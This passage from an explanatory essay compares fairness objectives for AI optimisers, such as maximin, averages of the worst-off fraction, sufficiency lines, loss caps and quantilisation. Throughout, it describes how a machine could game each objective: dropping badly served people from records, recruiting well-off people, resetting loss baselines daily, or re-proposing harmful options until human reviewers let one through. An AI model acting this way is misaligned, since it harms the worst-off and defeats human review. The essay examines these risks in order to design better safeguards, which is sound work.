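When the lowest two of five people are counted, A scores 25 and C scores 11, so a small gain for Ana no longer justifies bringing Ben down from 40 to 11. But D scores 49.5, and it scores higher than both A and C if the fraction includes even a small part of the second-lowest person, so no fraction selects A.

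The designer also has to choose whether to average over the worst responses or the worst-off people. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work on risk-averse RLHF averaged over the worst fraction of a model's responses. That guards against occasional terrible answers, but it doesn't show whether the same people keep getting them. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) instead reports the mean utility of the worst-off 10% of users, alongside the mean for everyone. In one test, its method raised the overall mean by 1.1 percentage points and the mean of the worst-off 10% by 1.8, compared with training on labels guessed by a model.

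The formula takes an ordinary average within the chosen fraction. If a machine takes nine of Ana's 10 points and raises Ben from 40 to 50, the average of the lowest two still rises from 25 to 25.5. The World Bank's previous measure, which tracked the average income of the poorest 40% in each country, had a similar problem. The bank's *Global Prosperity Gap* explains that the measure mostly reflected people near the top of that group and largely ignored the very poorest.

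A machine can also raise the figure by recruiting well-off people. If five people at 80 join the five in option A, the lowest 40% contains four people instead of two, and their average rises from 25 to 40 even though nobody's life has changed. Reporting results for every fraction, as *Who Should We Listen to More?* does, makes it easier to notice when the gains don't reach the worst-off, but it doesn't settle which fraction an optimiser should maximise.

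Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, propose a more general formula. They thought that Rawls and Harsanyi had drawn too sharp a contrast between maximin and the average. Their formula scores an outcome by its lowest weighted average over a set $\Pi$ of permitted weights:

$$V(x) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_i \pi_i\, u_i(x)$$

If $\Pi$ contains only equal weights, the objective is the average. If $\Pi$ contains every possible set of weights that add up to 1, the objective is maximin. If nobody can have more than half the weight, it is the average of the lowest two. If each set of weights divides the weight equally among one group's members, it is the lowest group average, as in worst-group training.

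This formula selects A if $\Pi$ guarantees everyone a weight of between about 0.5% and 0.75% and lets the worst-off person have the rest. If the guaranteed weight is lower, the formula selects C, and if it is higher, it selects D.

### A guaranteed minimum

A designer can instead require that everyone reach a minimum and then maximise average utility. Rawls called this restricted utility and found it hard to argue against. It allows large gains for better-off people without letting anyone fall below the minimum.

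The choice then depends on where the line is. Moving it from 10 to 11 changes the choice from A to C. If the line is at 12, no option qualifies, and the machine needs another instruction. An instruction to get as many people as possible above the line would rank A and D equally, and D would win if the average broke the tie. The instruction would also give the machine no reason to help Ana unless it could bring her to 12.

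The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of sufficientism that handles this case better. Sufficientism gives absolute priority to people below a line. This version first ignores anything above the line and applies a prioritarian formula to what remains. It compares levels above the line only if two outcomes tie. Using $-1/u$, it selects A if the line is at 10 and C if it is at 11. If the line is at 12, it selects A again, because the other four people then also count as losing something under C.

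The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to set the line, including people's intuitions about a decent life, the least that meets basic needs and a third of the median income. A machine can exploit a line based on the median, because that line moves with everyone else's level. Option A has a median of 50, so the line is at 16.7 and Ana falls short. If the machine lowers Ben and Cai to 30, the median drops to 30 and the line falls to 10, so Ana meets it without gaining anything.

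### Rights and caps on losses

Rawls ranked the basic liberties above the difference principle. A designer can copy this by deleting any option that violates a right before the machine compares the rest. For example, if C required jailing Eli without trial, a maximin machine would drop C and choose A over D. But if the machine could reach C through lawful taxes, the rule wouldn't exclude it. The rule protects only the rights the designer has listed, and only against violations the system can detect.

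Caps on losses protect people from large harms even if no particular right is at stake. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows how to combine them with an average when training an AI model:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_n w_n U_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_n \ge b_n \text{ for every person } n$$

Here $w_n$ is person $n$'s weight, and $U_n$ measures how much better they do than they would if the model chose at random between the two options in each decision. Setting $b_n$ to zero means nobody may do worse than under random choice. A designer can also let each person lose up to a fixed fraction of the most they could have gained. The solution maximises a weighted sum in which extra weight goes only to people who would otherwise fall below their limit.

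The same paper estimated 2,387 people's preferences over language model answers and calculated how each person would fare. Both maximizing the plain total and using standard RLHF left some people worse off than random choice would. With the limits in place, nobody fell below them, but the average outcome worsened as the limits became stricter. A few people accounted for this decline, because protecting them required choices that many others disliked. The paper also warns that whoever sets the limits gains power, and it leaves open who that should be.

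Every cap needs a baseline for measuring losses. Suppose a machine follows maximin but may not make anyone lose more than five points. It can't choose C if the baseline is A, because Eli would lose 69 points. If the baseline is C, the cap allows all three options, and the machine stays at C.

This gives the machine another way to game the objective. If it resets the baseline each day to people's current levels, it can take five points from Eli every day without breaking the rule. It could bring everyone from A to C in 14 days, as long as each step raised Ana's level slightly. A baseline fixed at the start prevents this, but it goes out of date. If economic growth later raises Eli from 80 to 120, the machine can take away the whole gain without recording a loss.

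Random choice is a weak baseline for a similar reason. If the machine is choosing between A and D, random choice gives Ana 9.5 on average, so her 9 under D counts as a loss. If the alternative to D leaves her at 4, random choice gives her only 6.5 on average, so D counts as a gain of 2.5. An agent that influences which options are available can therefore make a harmful choice look acceptable by pairing it with a worse one.

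Designers can instead compare what people get with the best they could have had, as Brodkey and colleagues do for groups. But an agent can then lower the standard by reducing what is possible for a group. The best baseline may be what would have happened without the agent, though nobody observes that directly. US regulators also have to choose a baseline. Febrizio and colleagues explain that the 2023 guidance let agencies compare a rule either with a world in which Congress had passed the underlying law or with one in which it hadn't.

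### Weaker search and human review

A machine that examines fewer options is less likely to find an extreme one. Suppose again that one option in 10,000 has the highest floor but greatly harms everyone else. Suppose also that the floors of ordinary options follow a bell curve. The last column gives the expected highest floor among the ordinary options examined, in standard deviations above the average option's floor.

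| Options searched | Chance of finding an extreme option | Best ordinary floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 4.9 |

A search of 100 options nearly always avoids the extreme ones, but it gives the worst-off only about half the improvement that a search of a million could find among the ordinary options.

Another method, quantilisation, searches widely, then picks at random from the best 1% of options. In this example, it has about a 1% chance of picking an extreme option, however many options it examines. The floor it achieves is about 2.7 standard deviations above average. The drift penalty in RLHF works similarly.

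These methods help if harmful options are rare. If 5% of the options raise the recorded floor by driving badly served people out of the data, those options could fill the entire top 1%. A drift penalty also offers little protection if the original model already harms some groups.

Human reviewers can reject options that the formula ranks too highly. Anyone who saw all the levels would notice how much the other four people lose when C replaces A. But a harmful option can still get through if the machine offers its next choice after each rejection. If reviewers catch 99% of harmful options, their mistakes are independent, and the machine has found 100 such options, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Stopping the search after a few rejections reduces this risk but loses good options that would have come later. Reviewers who rely on the machine's records may also never learn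 that someone is missing from them.

### When the records are wrong

The alternative formulas, rights and caps address the worst-off-first rule's willingness to permit enormous losses to others for tiny gains at the bottom. They use the same records as the rule, so they can't correct a falsely recorded minimum. The table shows what happens to option A's scores if Ana is missing from the data.

| Score for option A | With Ana | Without Ana |
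|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | 10 | 40 |
| Average of the lowest 40% | 25 | 43.75 |
| Average of $-1/u$ | −0.035 | −0.019 |
| Share of people at or above 11 | 80% | 100% |
| Average of everyone | 48 | 57.5 |

Every score improves, although nobody is better off. A cap on losses doesn't help either, since the system no longer records what happens to Ana.

Better measurement can help with this. An organisation can keep people on the list after they leave and estimate how they are doing. It can survey the whole population instead of only its current users, and check a reward model's scores against answers that people have independently verified. None of these steps changes the ranking of options when the records are accurate, so maximin would still select C.

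A different formula only partly addresses misreporting. It can reduce what people gain by lying, as Goldilocks does for citizens' assemblies by limiting the highest chances of being selected, but it can't identify who lied.

### The average under the same tests

The average is the most common alternative to a worst-off-first objective, and it is open to many of the same kinds of gaming. It rises whenever someone below it leaves the data, so under option A a machine would gain from losing either Ben or Ana, whereas under maximin it would gain only from losing Ana. Recruiting five people at 80 would also raise the average from 48 to 64 but leave the minimum at 10.

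People can also manipulate the average by lying. Ana gets 10 from A and 9 from D. If she claims that A would give her 200, A's total rises to 430, above D's 369, and the machine selects it. She gains one point, and the other four lose 130 between them. Under leximin, Eli can claim that C would give him only 8. The machine then selects A instead of C, and he gets 80 instead of 11. Capping reports at 100 would stop Ana's lie but not Eli's, so in this respect the average is easier to protect.

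The average does worst when many people can each gain a little from one person's loss. In a population of a million, it permits a machine to take all 10 of Ana's points if everyone else gains just over 0.00001. The prioritarian formula at $k = 1$ would never permit that, because its penalty grows without limit as Ana's level approaches zero, but it would let her fall to any level above zero if enough people gained. If the records are accurate and C is available, maximin never leaves Ana with less than 11, however many people would gain from lowering her level.
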